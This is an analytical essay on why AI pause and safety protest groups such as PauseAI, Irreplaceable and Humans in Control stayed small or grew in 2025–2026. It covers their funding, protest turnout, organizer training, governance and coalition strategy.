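The British branch, PauseAI UK, costs about £100,000 a year, including staff. The global organization paid for it until mid-2026, so the $600,000 probably includes that money. PauseAI US has its own leaders and finances. In 2026 it had about 30 local groups and hoped to reach 75 by the end of the year.

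| Organization | Money | Period |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Under $600,000 spent | 2023 to mid-2026 |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 a year | 2026 |
| Momentum | $577,000 spent | 2019 |
| Sunrise | About $1 million raised | 2017 to fall 2018 |
| Kairos | $50 million raised | Two years from 2026 |

Before its sit-in, Sunrise raised money about three times as fast as PauseAI spent it, and Sunrise worked in only one country. So a lack of money could plausibly have kept PauseAI small.

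AI safety as a whole has more money, however. Kairos, which develops talent for the field and helps start new organizations, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Kairos can spend about 125 times as much per year as PauseAI has. Coefficient Giving has also funded Ayni, so it is familiar with movement training.

The pause groups also lose some donations because Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, harshly criticizes people in AI safety who work for AI companies or cooperate with them. One policy advocate she had criticized refused to fund PauseAI US or the other PauseAI organization while they share a name. Another possible donor found her stance appealing, partly because a group that attacks AI companies is unlikely to get much money from their employees.

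### Turnout

London has held the largest of these protests. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. One was Joseph Miller, now the group's director. By early 2025, the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross. PauseAI UK organized the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with the harms AI already causes. Pull the Plug put the turnout at 500. Each group drew about half of the marchers, so PauseAI may have brought out only about 150. Miller says the total is uncertain because nobody could see the whole crowd at once.

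Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) reported that PauseAI's rally on November 21 drew around 1,000 people, but Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026) reported "hundreds" marching from the BBC to Downing Street that day. The higher figure may have come from the organizers, so a safer estimate is several hundred to 1,000.

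Mills also reports that hundreds of people attended the March Against the Machines on December 5. Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion organized the march, which Pull the Plug had advertised as a national demonstration, offering buses to London. Kumar (2026) describes the same march in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* but doesn't estimate turnout.

| Date | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI's first | A handful |
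| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first, at Google DeepMind | 2 |
| Before spring 2025 | PauseAI UK's largest so far | Under 50 |
| February 2026 | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, King's Cross | About 300 |
| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI, BBC to Downing Street | Several hundred to 1,000 |
| December 5, 2026 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, same route | Hundreds |

PauseAI UK has said that its protests double in size about every seven months. At that rate, 300 people in February would have become about 700 by late November, which fits the reports. But the trend rests on a few rough counts, and Miller has said that nobody should take the exact figure seriously. One protest in February 2025 was much smaller than the trend implied. Miller says he was busy and put less work into it, and that turnout always depends heavily on how much work goes into organizing. His account supports the view that organizing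 capacity limits turnout, though it is one person's impression.

Turnout at AI pause protests has been small compared with the climate strikes, but not compared with the first protests of groups that later grew. Sunrise's sit-in involved about 200 people, and Extinction Rebellion's launch drew more than 1,000. But Extinction Rebellion occupied London's bridges within three weeks of its launch, while PauseAI took three and a half years to draw a crowd of similar size.

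### The surge of September 2026

PauseAI UK had its trigger event in September 2026. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that news stories had described AI agents hacking companies, and that an Anthropic researcher had warned of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Foot wrote that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. Miller told him that growth had been steady for three years and then "suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

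This was partly luck, but PauseAI had also prepared by scheduling a free training conference for organizers in London on September 5 and 6, just as the surge began. Momentum's trainers would have recommended something similar if the date of the surge had been predictable.

Turnout on November 21 was modest. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so even if 1,000 people came and all were new recruits, at most 5% of those who had signed up took part. Hahrie Han's experiment with phone invitations suggests that this rate isn't unusual, and many of those who signed up with PauseAI probably lived far from London.

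PauseAI UK had too few active members to absorb so many newcomers. Earlier in the year Miller counted about 20 volunteers who worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 people who came to events fairly reliably. If those 20 volunteers had divided up half-hour conversations with 20,000 newcomers, each would have needed 500 hours, or almost 14 years at three hours a month.

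Mass training would have been much faster. Under the assumptions of the invented example above, 20 trainers could reach 20,000 people in six rounds, or twelve weeks, if all 20 could lead a training. A list of that many people would also have suited the experiment with trained and untrained recruiters, since PauseAI couldn't have called everyone on it.

### What PauseAI teaches its organizers

PauseAI's first training conference, PauseCon, brought about 60 volunteers to London in June 2025. They attended workshops on organizing and communication, learned about AI governance, handed out flyers and held a protest. The guest speakers came from AI safety, not from other movements. German volunteers went home and organized a petition that 150 professors signed. Another participant, Didier Coeurnelle, later funded the next PauseCon, held in Brussels in February 2026, which ended with a public conference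 in the European Parliament.

PauseAI US ran its own PauseCon in Washington in 2026. Its organizers held a lobbying workshop and scheduled meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 people. Organizers from New York, Boise and Anchorage described what had worked for them. One had talked to people waiting in line at a music festival, and others immediately made plans to copy the idea. According to one participant, the protest at the Capitol attracted little notice from outsiders and mainly strengthened the group's sense of itself.

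The September 2026 conference offered workshops on explaining catastrophic risk, building local chapters, and planning campaigns and coalitions. PauseAI offered three nights' lodging so that cost wouldn't keep anyone away, and asked for people who would commit significant time to volunteering (*PauseCon London ’26*). The conference has the same selection problem as Momentum because its attendees are already keen.

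One software developer's case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the training. The developer had been worrying about AI since 2025 and joined in January 2026 after watching a recorded talk from the first PauseCon. The developer then went to the Brussels conference, met people with the same worries in person for the first time, and quit a job in March to volunteer full time. PauseCon clearly mattered, but the developer was already worried and had joined before attending, and meeting other people seems to have mattered at least as much as the lessons.

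Volunteers can also learn from a written guide, in which PauseAI tells local organizers to find a partner, set up a chat group and get training. PauseAI directs them to more than 70 organizations that offer training, so an AI pause group that wants a movement school doesn't have to start one. It also tells organizers to recruit friends first, to end every approach with a specific request, such as an invitation to tomorrow's meeting, and to meet new volunteers one-on-one to agree on a role. It suggests a talk that starts with the speaker's own story, then covers the problem, the solution and an immediate action, much as Marshall Ganz teaches.

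Most of this is structure-based organizing, along with a lot of lobbying. The guide's sample campaign plan aims to win the support of one US representative and two senators by publishing 10 newspaper articles and letters and getting constituents to make 50 phone calls and send 50 letters. That is sensible work for a group of ten, but it is closer to conventional advocacy than to Momentum's mass protest.

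A little help can make a large difference to this kind of work. One volunteer in Australia spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician and then handled the meeting badly. Newer volunteers there get sample emails and can take an experienced colleague to their first meeting, neither of which required a conference.

### Founding local groups

PauseAI's German branch has a routine for starting local groups. A volunteer comes forward to lead, or the branch finds a leader through AI safety circles and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. A full-time volunteer plans the first event with the new group, travels to its city, and helps with flyers and online publicity. The group then joins a monthly call with the others, and the branch tracks its progress. If the local leader has to leave, the branch tries to keep the group going.

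This is coaching rather than a course, and it deals with turnover, which Sunrise handled badly. But it depends heavily on one traveling volunteer. IfNotNow had the same problem until volunteers took over Dani Moscovitch's trainings.

PauseAI hopes to do the same through what it calls "recursive organising", in which organizers train new organizers, who then train others. The idea comes partly from Ella Baker, who worked this way in the civil rights movement, and from Han's research on how groups develop activists. Otpor also grew this way. According to PauseAI, people who attended the first PauseCon have already trained a second and third generation of volunteers, some of whom have founded or run national branches.

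New groups fail easily. PauseAI's leaders say that some ended when one or two people got busy or moved away, and that growth at that stage was something of a "random walk". If a branch starts with ten groups and loses half of them each year, it has to found five a year to stay at ten.

PauseAI's leaders evidently know the literature behind Momentum. They cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer and the Englers on the moment of the whirlwind, and argue that a movement must already exist when that moment arrives. So they mostly lack practice and the time to train many people, rather than ideas. PauseAI has nothing on the scale of Sunrise Semester, and most of its organizers get a weekend together rather than months.

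### A charter and a brand licence

PauseAI's branches agree to a small set of founding documents, equivalent to movement DNA, that cover its values, mission, public positions, messaging guidance, and code of conduct. A branch may add to these but not contradict them, and decides almost everything else for itself.

PauseAI has stronger means of controlling its branches than Momentum recommends. Each branch uses the name under a licence that the global organization can revoke. PauseAI is also arranging to control the web domains and social media accounts that branches rely on, which would let it expel a branch and keep its website. Local groups pass important press requests up to the national or global team. Sunrise's hubs had much more freedom to act in Sunrise's name.

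The control is stricter because a branch could easily drift toward opposing data centers or AI-generated art. A director of the Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. One sympathetic marcher complained that even a PauseAI speech at the February 2026 protest never mentioned extinction.

PauseAI publishes its structure and has been more open about its hierarchy than Sunrise was, but the structure gives members little power. A leadership group of around 20 people used to set the direction. A small executive team has replaced it, and senior volunteers and branch leaders can give their views through an advisory council. Sunrise's volunteer council was also only advisory, and PauseAI may face the same complaints that Sunrise did once it has thousands of active members.

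The licence has an obvious gap, since PauseAI US isn't bound by it. What one organization does affects how people see the other.

### Avoiding polarization

PauseAI differs from Momentum more in its attitude to conflict than in its structure. PauseAI says it wants a broad movement that appeals across mainstream politics, and that its protests are meant to show how many people care, not to rebel against anyone. It borrows from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought movements impress politicians by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI UK uses a measured tone and positive imagery, and thinks members who have never protested before make it more appealing to the public.

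In Bill Moyer's scheme, movements need citizens, reformers, change agents and rebels. PauseAI calls itself a change agent, meaning that it organizes citizens, and it leaves rebellion to others. Momentum's method relies on escalation, which requires some rebels. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, so it can't stage a sit-in like Sunrise's.

The two positions conflict less than they seem, because by polarization Momentum means division over an issue, while PauseAI mostly fears division between parties. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, a former climate campaigner, who regrets that climate change became partisan in the United States and says AI must avoid this "at all costs". A group could force politicians of both parties to take a position on a pause without favoring either party. Data center opponents seem to have done something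 similar locally.

Caution does draw less attention. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind for a week in 2025, told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him and that he wanted to do something harder to ignore. But a more confrontational movement runs a greater risk of threats and violence. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist said to be a senior member of another group, Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, and PauseAI's leaders believe one violent faction could destroy the movement's legitimacy.

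### Short of money or short of organizers?

When PauseAI appealed for donations in mid-2026, it said it was held back by a lack of money rather than a lack of demand. It said concern about AI was already widespread, but it lacked the capacity to absorb and develop willing people. Money and capacity can both be the limit if money pays for organizers, as in the earlier example of the city group.

But the claims fit less well with recursive organizing, which is supposed to multiply capacity without central hiring. If volunteers train more volunteers, a shortage of money should slow growth only a little, and if growth needs paid staff at every step, the process isn't yet recursive. The evidence from the branches is mixed. PauseAI admits that some of them could handle more newcomers than they were getting. A director of the Australian branch said its volunteers would carry on if the global organization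 ran out of money, although the branch had benefited from the organization's advice and materials.

PauseAI expected to run out of money in October 2026, but a donation then gave it enough for two more months. It held its largest rally in November, near the end of that period. So turnout probably grew because of September's news and the organizers' work, without a large increase in funding beforehand, unless the newcomers brought donations.

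PauseAI's plans for additional money have changed over time. At the time of one undated plan, it had about €90,000 in the bank and intended to hire an organizing director even without further funding. With €200,000 more, it would hire a social media director, a video maker and a web designer. With €600,000, it would add directors for campaigns, the press and policy. It promised more for national and local branches only at €1.2 million. It already had free Google advertising worth $10,000 a month. Most of the plan would have reached more people without giving them much help once they arrived.

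By mid-2026 PauseAI instead said it needed money for local groups, training, tools and community spaces. That request was better suited to a group with tens of thousands of sign-ups and few volunteers. Fournes was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. Miller was more cautious. He gave PauseAI UK about a 20% chance of gaining 10,000 volunteers, each giving five hours a month, before AI transforms the world, and about a 50% chance if it had ten staff. That target was about a hundred times the number of people who then came regularly. Both men were raising funds.

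### How much the public cares

In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 72% of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023 (Transformer). In a November 2025 Edelman poll, 32% of Americans trusted AI, compared with 87% of people in China. In a survey in France by the AI safety center CeSIA, people wanted to slow or pause AI development, but one commentator familiar with the results said they didn't seem to want to associate with PauseAI.

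Approval of this sort takes no effort, and politicians seem to know it. An Australian politician's aide told the volunteer who had spent six hours on an email that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found this hard to believe, because surveys showed that about four in five Australians worried about AI's negative effects. In February 2026 Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with it but needed more public support before she could act.

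Even people who already worry about AI don't always turn up. At one point in 2026, only a little over 1,000 people had pledged to join a march on Washington inspired by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI. One advocate complained that more people than that work in AI safety.

Opponents of data centers had no single national school to train them, yet they beat a well-funded industry in almost every local vote on November 3, 2026. Americans voted that day on 41 local measures concerning data centers in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

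These campaigns had advantages that a pause campaign lacks. Neighbors already know one another, the proposed building has a specific site, and the vote has a set date. Voting also takes far less time than joining a march. The results therefore show that people will act against the AI industry when it affects them directly, but they are weak evidence of how many would march for a treaty, because a resident who doesn't want a data center next door might accept one in the next state.

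PauseAI could try to recruit data center opponents, and its guide suggests approaching environmental groups and unions. But its leaders are wary of general hostility to AI, and fear that the industry will portray data center opponents as saboteurs or foreign agents. The Australian branch answers questions about data centers with facts, then returns to the risk of extinction. PauseAI has chosen an issue with less immediate public demand because it thinks the danger is greater. That choice would limit its size for a while even if it had plenty of money and trained organizers.

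### The habit of insider persuasion

Some people think the real limit is the culture of AI safety. People in the field have mostly tried to persuade those in charge by taking jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks. Social Change Lab concluded in 2025 that most advocacy had been "disconnected from broader public energy" (Transformer). Elmore has said PauseAI US's protests were often very small because people who truly understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

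Transformer credits insider work with parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump revoked the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. A group of political funds backed by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates. California Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, a fairly modest safety bill, after the industry opposed it.

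The insider explanation accounts for two of the others, money and organizers. If the people who know most about the danger prefer research and lobbying, their donations and talent go there, as the Kairos grant suggests. The insider explanation covers demand less well, since insiders can also create the trigger events that protest groups need. The surge of September 2026, for example, began partly with a warning from inside Anthropic.

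Skeptics say a mass movement would do harm. The writer Anton Leicht thinks it would spread simplistic ideas, muddy the policy debate, and hurt reasonable organizations by associating them with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would take over any alliance with other critics of AI. A related worry is that skilled politicians or the AI companies could capture the movement. For example, the companies might set up a regulator they control and use it to ban everyone's research but their own.

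PauseAI's leaders reply that the public will turn against AI whatever PauseAI does, and that a movement with a clear demand and a shared charter is harder to capture than a crowd. They also point to their members' experience. When a volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines for AI, a representative from another branch who had worked on climate quickly warned that companies could misuse such schemes, as they had with greenwashing. This supports bringing in people from other movements. It is also better evidence that PauseAI can resist capture than the charter is, because the charter hasn't yet faced a serious attempt.

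PauseAI's leaders mainly argue that experts can convince politicians but can't give them a reason to take risks, because a politician who agrees in private gains nothing by acting if no voter will notice. Critics answered that the US government had banned an AI model, Anthropic's Fable, without any mass movement demanding it. The leaders conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, but argued that one executive can undo overnight what another has done, and that an international treaty would need lasting support in many countries.

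PauseAI UK's clearest results did not require a large turnout. In August 2025, more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, after the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving it to the AI Security Institute. A few months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, though perhaps for other reasons. That October, two MPs, one lord and four or five staff attended PauseAI UK's screening of a documentary in Parliament. A few persistent volunteers can do this kind of work, and a larger movement would mostly help by making sympathetic politicians less afraid to speak up.

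## Climate organizers who moved into AI campaigning in 2026

By the end of August 2026, two co-founders of the climate group 350.org were running new American organizations that campaign on AI. Phil Aroneanu leads Irreplaceable, and Jon Warnow leads Humans in Control. 350.org dates from 2008, so both had learned to organize years before Momentum held its first training. Their new groups run their own campaigns and are not organizer-training institutes, but their first months are a partial test of whether AI campaigns had stayed small because few people in them knew how to build a movement. If that was the reason, the campaigns should have grown once people with that skill arrived.

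### Irreplaceable

Irreplaceable launched on August 28 with veterans of 350.org and Sunrise, according to a report in The Atlantic cited by Wise (*Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, 2026). Aroneanu had spent two decades leading climate and democracy campaigns, including work at the American Civil Liberties Union (Hill Heat, *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work*, 2026). Leaders from civil rights organizations and national labor unions also helped found the group (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026).

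Irreplaceable demands "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". A say means that ordinary Americans decide how and where companies use AI. A stake means an economy that works for more people than just the AI companies and their executives. The slowdown would prevent the development of AI systems that "pose existential risks to humans and the planet". The wording leaves open who would decide which systems pose such risks.

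Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets a goal for each year from 2026 to 2029. In 2026 the group wants to bring in "millions of people" who are angry about data centers, electricity bills, layoffs or what AI is doing to children. In 2027 it plans to gather workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders, along with labor, consumer, child safety and climate organizations, to agree on a federal agenda. In 2028 it plans to press every candidate to endorse all three demands. In 2029 it plans to push a new president and Congress to act within a hundred days, and it expects hundreds of angry people at the town halls of members of Congress who side with the AI companies. The group aims to have binding rules in law by January 1, 2030.

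The plan depends on a president who responds to pressure, as did Sunrise's first strategy, which collapsed when Trump won in 2016. It also assumes that the systems the group fears won't exist before 2030.

Irreplaceable's campaign strategist, Jeremy Ornstein, came from Sunrise. He was its public narrative lead, co-wrote viral ads and trained hundreds of spokespeople, according to Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows*. Sunrise modeled its mass trainings largely on Momentum's, so Irreplaceable is indirectly linked to Momentum.

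In September Ornstein joined the Frame Fellowship, a ten-week program in San Francisco that chose 14 people from hundreds of applicants. It offers funding, help with production and workshops with mentors. Ornstein's project was a show of interviews with strangers on the street about the biggest questions in AI. By 2026 AI safety had a selective training program, but it taught people how to win an audience. Its graduates would still have to learn elsewhere how to recruit and lead volunteers.

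### Humans in Control

Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 because grassroots advocacy seemed an important gap in work on AI safeguards. *Grassroots Engagement Director*, an early job advertisement from the group, sought someone to design its strategy from scratch and said an experienced candidate could become a co-founder. On August 10 Gates handed the top job to Warnow. Humans in Control (2026) says in its announcement that Warnow co-founded 350.org, helped organize the People's Climate March, worked on congressional and presidential campaigns, and has "substantially deeper experience" of building a grassroots organization than Gates.

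The founder gave up control after about seven months, presumably believing the group needed skills the founder lacked. This is good evidence that experienced organizers were scarce in AI safety. It also shows that a group can gain those skills without a training institute, by hiring someone from another movement.

Humans in Control uses a "snowflake" model, in which employees find volunteers and teach them to lead, and each of those volunteers then builds a team. This is structure-based organizing of the kind Marshall Ganz teaches. If one staff member can support ten leaders and each leader can keep ten people active, one salary supports 100 volunteers. If those ten leaders could each train ten more, who each led ten people, it would support 1,000. The group says the important question is whether teams continue "without close staff direction", because otherwise it can grow only as fast as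 it can hire.

The group concentrates on states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries. Volunteers will go to events and ask candidates from both parties what they would do about AI. This can work with few volunteers because candidates in those states spend months meeting voters in small groups. The near-term goal is to make it more likely that the next president takes executive action in early 2029. The longer-term goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it, which is close to what PauseAI wants.

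Warnow's group is frank about how it might fail. It says in-person organizing may grow too slowly to matter in 2028, and people may worry about scams, jobs and surveillance without wanting to organize around the loss of human control. Conservatives or progressives may not trust the group, and volunteers may end up campaigning for policies that don't reduce the danger. By the fall, the group had formed some volunteer teams and given talks in several states, but thought it was too early to judge the results.

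Humans in Control planned a modest student program. On Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, it asked for $25,000 to $75,000, or about $6,000 to $7,500 a chapter, to start four to ten campus chapters, beginning at the University of Virginia. Roughly a third of the money would pay for in-person training and gatherings, and chapter leaders would be unpaid. The group said it would count active volunteers and trained leaders, and would move the money elsewhere if the first campuses produced few of them. Those counts are a better measure of how well a group absorbs new people than the hubs and sign-ups that Sunrise reported.

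### The October 20 walkout

Irreplaceable was already hiring student organizers in August for October walkouts at more than 100 colleges, according to Wise. It therefore planned its first big protest before the September surge that brought PauseAI UK tens of thousands of sign-ups. The organizers then added that month's news to their case. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling on September 12 for slower progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warning two days later that people could lose control of the future to AI.

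The partner list grew from 18 organizations to 22 before the day. The partners Irreplaceable named included Sunrise, Campus Climate Network, Food & Water Watch, the Women's March, Public Citizen, National Nurses United and Humans in Control. Sunrise's involvement fits the wider mission it had adopted a year earlier. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US was on the list.

Some local organizing started late. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), the sign-up form for a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on October 13, invited participants to help organize a walkout a week away. Anyone could also register a new walkout on Irreplaceable's website.

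KQED reported rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses, at most half the number of colleges Irreplaceable had hoped for. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. At SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City, the walkout drew dozens of students from different majors, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026).

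If the 50 sites averaged between 25 and 100 people, the national total was between 1,250 and 5,000. The two reported crowds suggest a total in the lower half of that range, though a few large campuses could have raised it. Reporters' counts are useful because pictures of these protests can mislead. AI-generated coverage of a March rally outside Anthropic's office included an image of a dense crowd, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

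Irreplaceable's 50 sites were a lot for a group less than eight weeks old. PauseAI US had about 30 local groups after three years. But Sunrise, with about 200 active leaders, set off at least 100 local protests in the week after its 2018 sit-in, and Cosecha, with fifty coaches, claimed walkouts on more than 100 campuses in 2016. Irreplaceable also had the help of 22 partners, some with national memberships, and a month of alarming news. Its experienced staff evidently knew how to open many sites quickly, but they had much more trouble filling them, even in San Francisco, where people concerned about AI are probably easier to find than anywhere else in the country.

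The walkout got the demand onto local news. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported two days ahead that students wanted a national freeze and more public oversight. Protests of two dozen people rarely get a television preview, so the national plan probably brought each small site more attention than it would have had alone.

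### Paid organizers and unnamed donors

In an article for the cryptocurrency news site Protos, Wise argues against treating any of this as grassroots. Irreplaceable offered organizers $2,000 a week. Ornstein also worked for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that effective altruist donors have funded. Irreplaceable's privacy page mentions an education fund and an action fund, but Wise found no donors named there or on its other public pages. Wise also quotes a skeptic who called the campaign astroturfing, which means passing off a sponsor's campaign as a spontaneous public one.

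Each organizer was to cover about a dozen flagship campuses, so 100 colleges would need about nine organizers, at a combined $18,000 a week. Seven weeks would cost $126,000, more than half of what PauseAI spent in an average year. Each organizer's weekly pay would also be higher than that of either of Momentum's directors in 2024.

The charge is partly right. The Frame Fellowship, which is friendly to the cause, also says Irreplaceable "originated from the Center for AI safety". That is hard to reconcile with the group's website, which describes "everyday Americans, coming together". KQED's account of the founders may be accurate too, if the center started the project and then brought in climate, civil rights and union leaders. But supporters still can't find out who paid for the project.

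Wise's article is weaker on why this matters. It mentions crimes by people at the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX without connecting them to Irreplaceable, and it includes no reply from the group. It also doesn't show that anyone who walked out was paid or insincere. A campaign can have both a sponsor and real supporters, as the union-backed lobby for Medicare did. No more than two dozen people came to OpenAI's office, which suggests that money can't simply buy a crowd.

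Irreplaceable's public line is that the AI companies "have the money" and their opponents have the numbers. This doesn't answer the question about its donors, which it could do by publishing a list. Humans in Control has been more open. It publishes its gift policy, and it accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from founders or top executives. It also posted its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum and said it expected some readers to volunteer or donate. Members who join because they are angry at AI companies may still dislike taking money from those companies' employees, but they can find out that it happens.

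### Whether a broad demand still means a pause

The signs outside OpenAI's office read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". In Massachusetts, speakers were expected to talk about jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026). PauseAI tries to keep its branches away from most of these subjects.

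A broad movement brings in more people. An interviewee in Transformer's earlier article on whether AI safety could become a mass movement thinks the climate movement holds together because its many factions all want to slow and reverse global heating. Critics of AI have had no such shared goal to connect Hollywood writers on strike, towns fighting data centers and researchers worried about superintelligence. A freeze might become that goal, and one person can support it for several reasons. In *A human environmentalism*, the writer and 350.org co-founder Bill McKibben (2026) lists pollution, electricity, jobs and the chance that AI kills most or all people as good reasons to "pull the plug". However, McKibben calls the essay a digression from climate and promises to return to that subject.

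The MIT workshop's version of the demand was to pause AI development until there is a plan for "safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". This gives every partner a reason to want the pause, because each one's concern becomes a condition for ending it. But if a plan satisfied unions and privacy groups, most of the coalition might be content to end the pause before the problem of controlling advanced AI was solved.

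Congress could also divide the coalition by passing a child safety or job protection law that gives many of Irreplaceable's supporters something they wanted but leaves out the slowdown. Sunrise had similar trouble with its deliberately vague Green New Deal. Irreplaceable's answer is to ask candidates to support all three demands together, but politicians may well agree to all three in 2028 and deliver only the easiest.

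Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, uses the history of the nuclear freeze movement to argue for a single simple demand. The article describes how Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst, called in 1980 for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That year activists put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, and 59% of voters approved it in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Later referendums covered about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. In June 1982 about a million people rallied for the freeze in New York. Lovely appeared with Aroneanu at an Irreplaceable event two days before the article came out, so the article is advocacy, but its history is useful.

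Part of the nuclear freeze precedent is awkward for Irreplaceable. Forsberg made her freeze bilateral because she thought people avoided campaigns that called for unilateral measures. The Boston students called for a national freeze, and Irreplaceable's plan ends in federal law, so opponents can ask why American companies should stop while Chinese ones continue. The international agreement that Humans in Control and PauseAI want is closer to Forsberg's idea.

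The nuclear freeze also had religious and conservative support that the AI freeze mostly lacks so far. Lovely cites a historian of the movement, Henry Maar, who calls the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone", and the freeze won votes from Reagan's supporters. Similar partners exist for AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) was endorsed by conservative and religious groups such as the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and PauseAI. But the walkout's partners were mostly progressive groups, such as Schools Drop ICE. Irreplaceable plans to recruit faith leaders in 2027, but by then many conservatives may have decided that the AI freeze is a left-wing cause.

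### Everything rose at once

Environmental groups had begun to take positions on AI before the new organizations appeared. Low (2026) maps their early efforts in *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* Coalition work was newer to AI safety. According to the essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, PauseAI was until recently the only major group its author knew of that had done any coalition-building or activism.

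More money was available too. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes funding that goes partly to community discussions about AI in public libraries. Nothing links those grants to Irreplaceable. Blavity reports that progressive organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched the Guardrails Alliance, a political fund backed by tech workers and unions.

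| Date in 2026 | Event | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| March | Unions, religious groups and PauseAI back the Pro-Human AI Declaration | Coalition partners |
| May | Humanity AI announces its grants | Money |
| August 10 | Warnow takes over Humans in Control | Experienced leadership |
| August 28 | Irreplaceable launches | Experienced leadership and money |
| September 3 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to pause advanced AI development | Political opportunity |
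| September 8 to 14 | Company heads and researchers warn about AI | Public alarm |
| October 20 | National walkout | |

The modest walkout is a little more informative than a huge one would have been, because any of these changes could have caused a huge one. If a lack of experienced leaders had been the only thing holding AI campaigns back, Irreplaceable should have drawn larger crowds, especially with money, partners and alarming news to help. The result therefore counts against the simplest version of the skill explanation, and equally against the idea that money alone, at least at this scale, would have been enough.

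The walkout is weaker evidence about training. Aroneanu and Ornstein are experienced leaders, but training institutes mainly produce local organizers, and Irreplaceable had almost no time to develop them. Sunrise had spent 19 months recruiting before its sit-in, and most of the participants had lived and campaigned together. Some of Irreplaceable's local organizers may have had a week to prepare. The nuclear freeze movement took more than two years to fill Central Park, so it would be premature to judge Irreplaceable after eight weeks.

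Irreplaceable could use its own records to estimate roughly how much a skilled organizer adds. Its paid organizers looked after flagship campuses, while volunteers elsewhere could register walkouts without one. It could compare turnout at the two kinds of site, adjusting for college size. The flagship campuses were probably easier places to organize to begin with, so the comparison would tend to overstate the paid organizers' effect. If even the flagship campuses drew only dozens of people, lack of skill was probably not the main problem.

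The number of walkouts that become lasting groups matters more. Irreplaceable paid by the week, which suggests it hired at least some organizers only for the walkout, and by November it wasn't actively hiring for any role. If those organizers left after October 20, each new campus group lost its coach when its members needed to decide what to do next.
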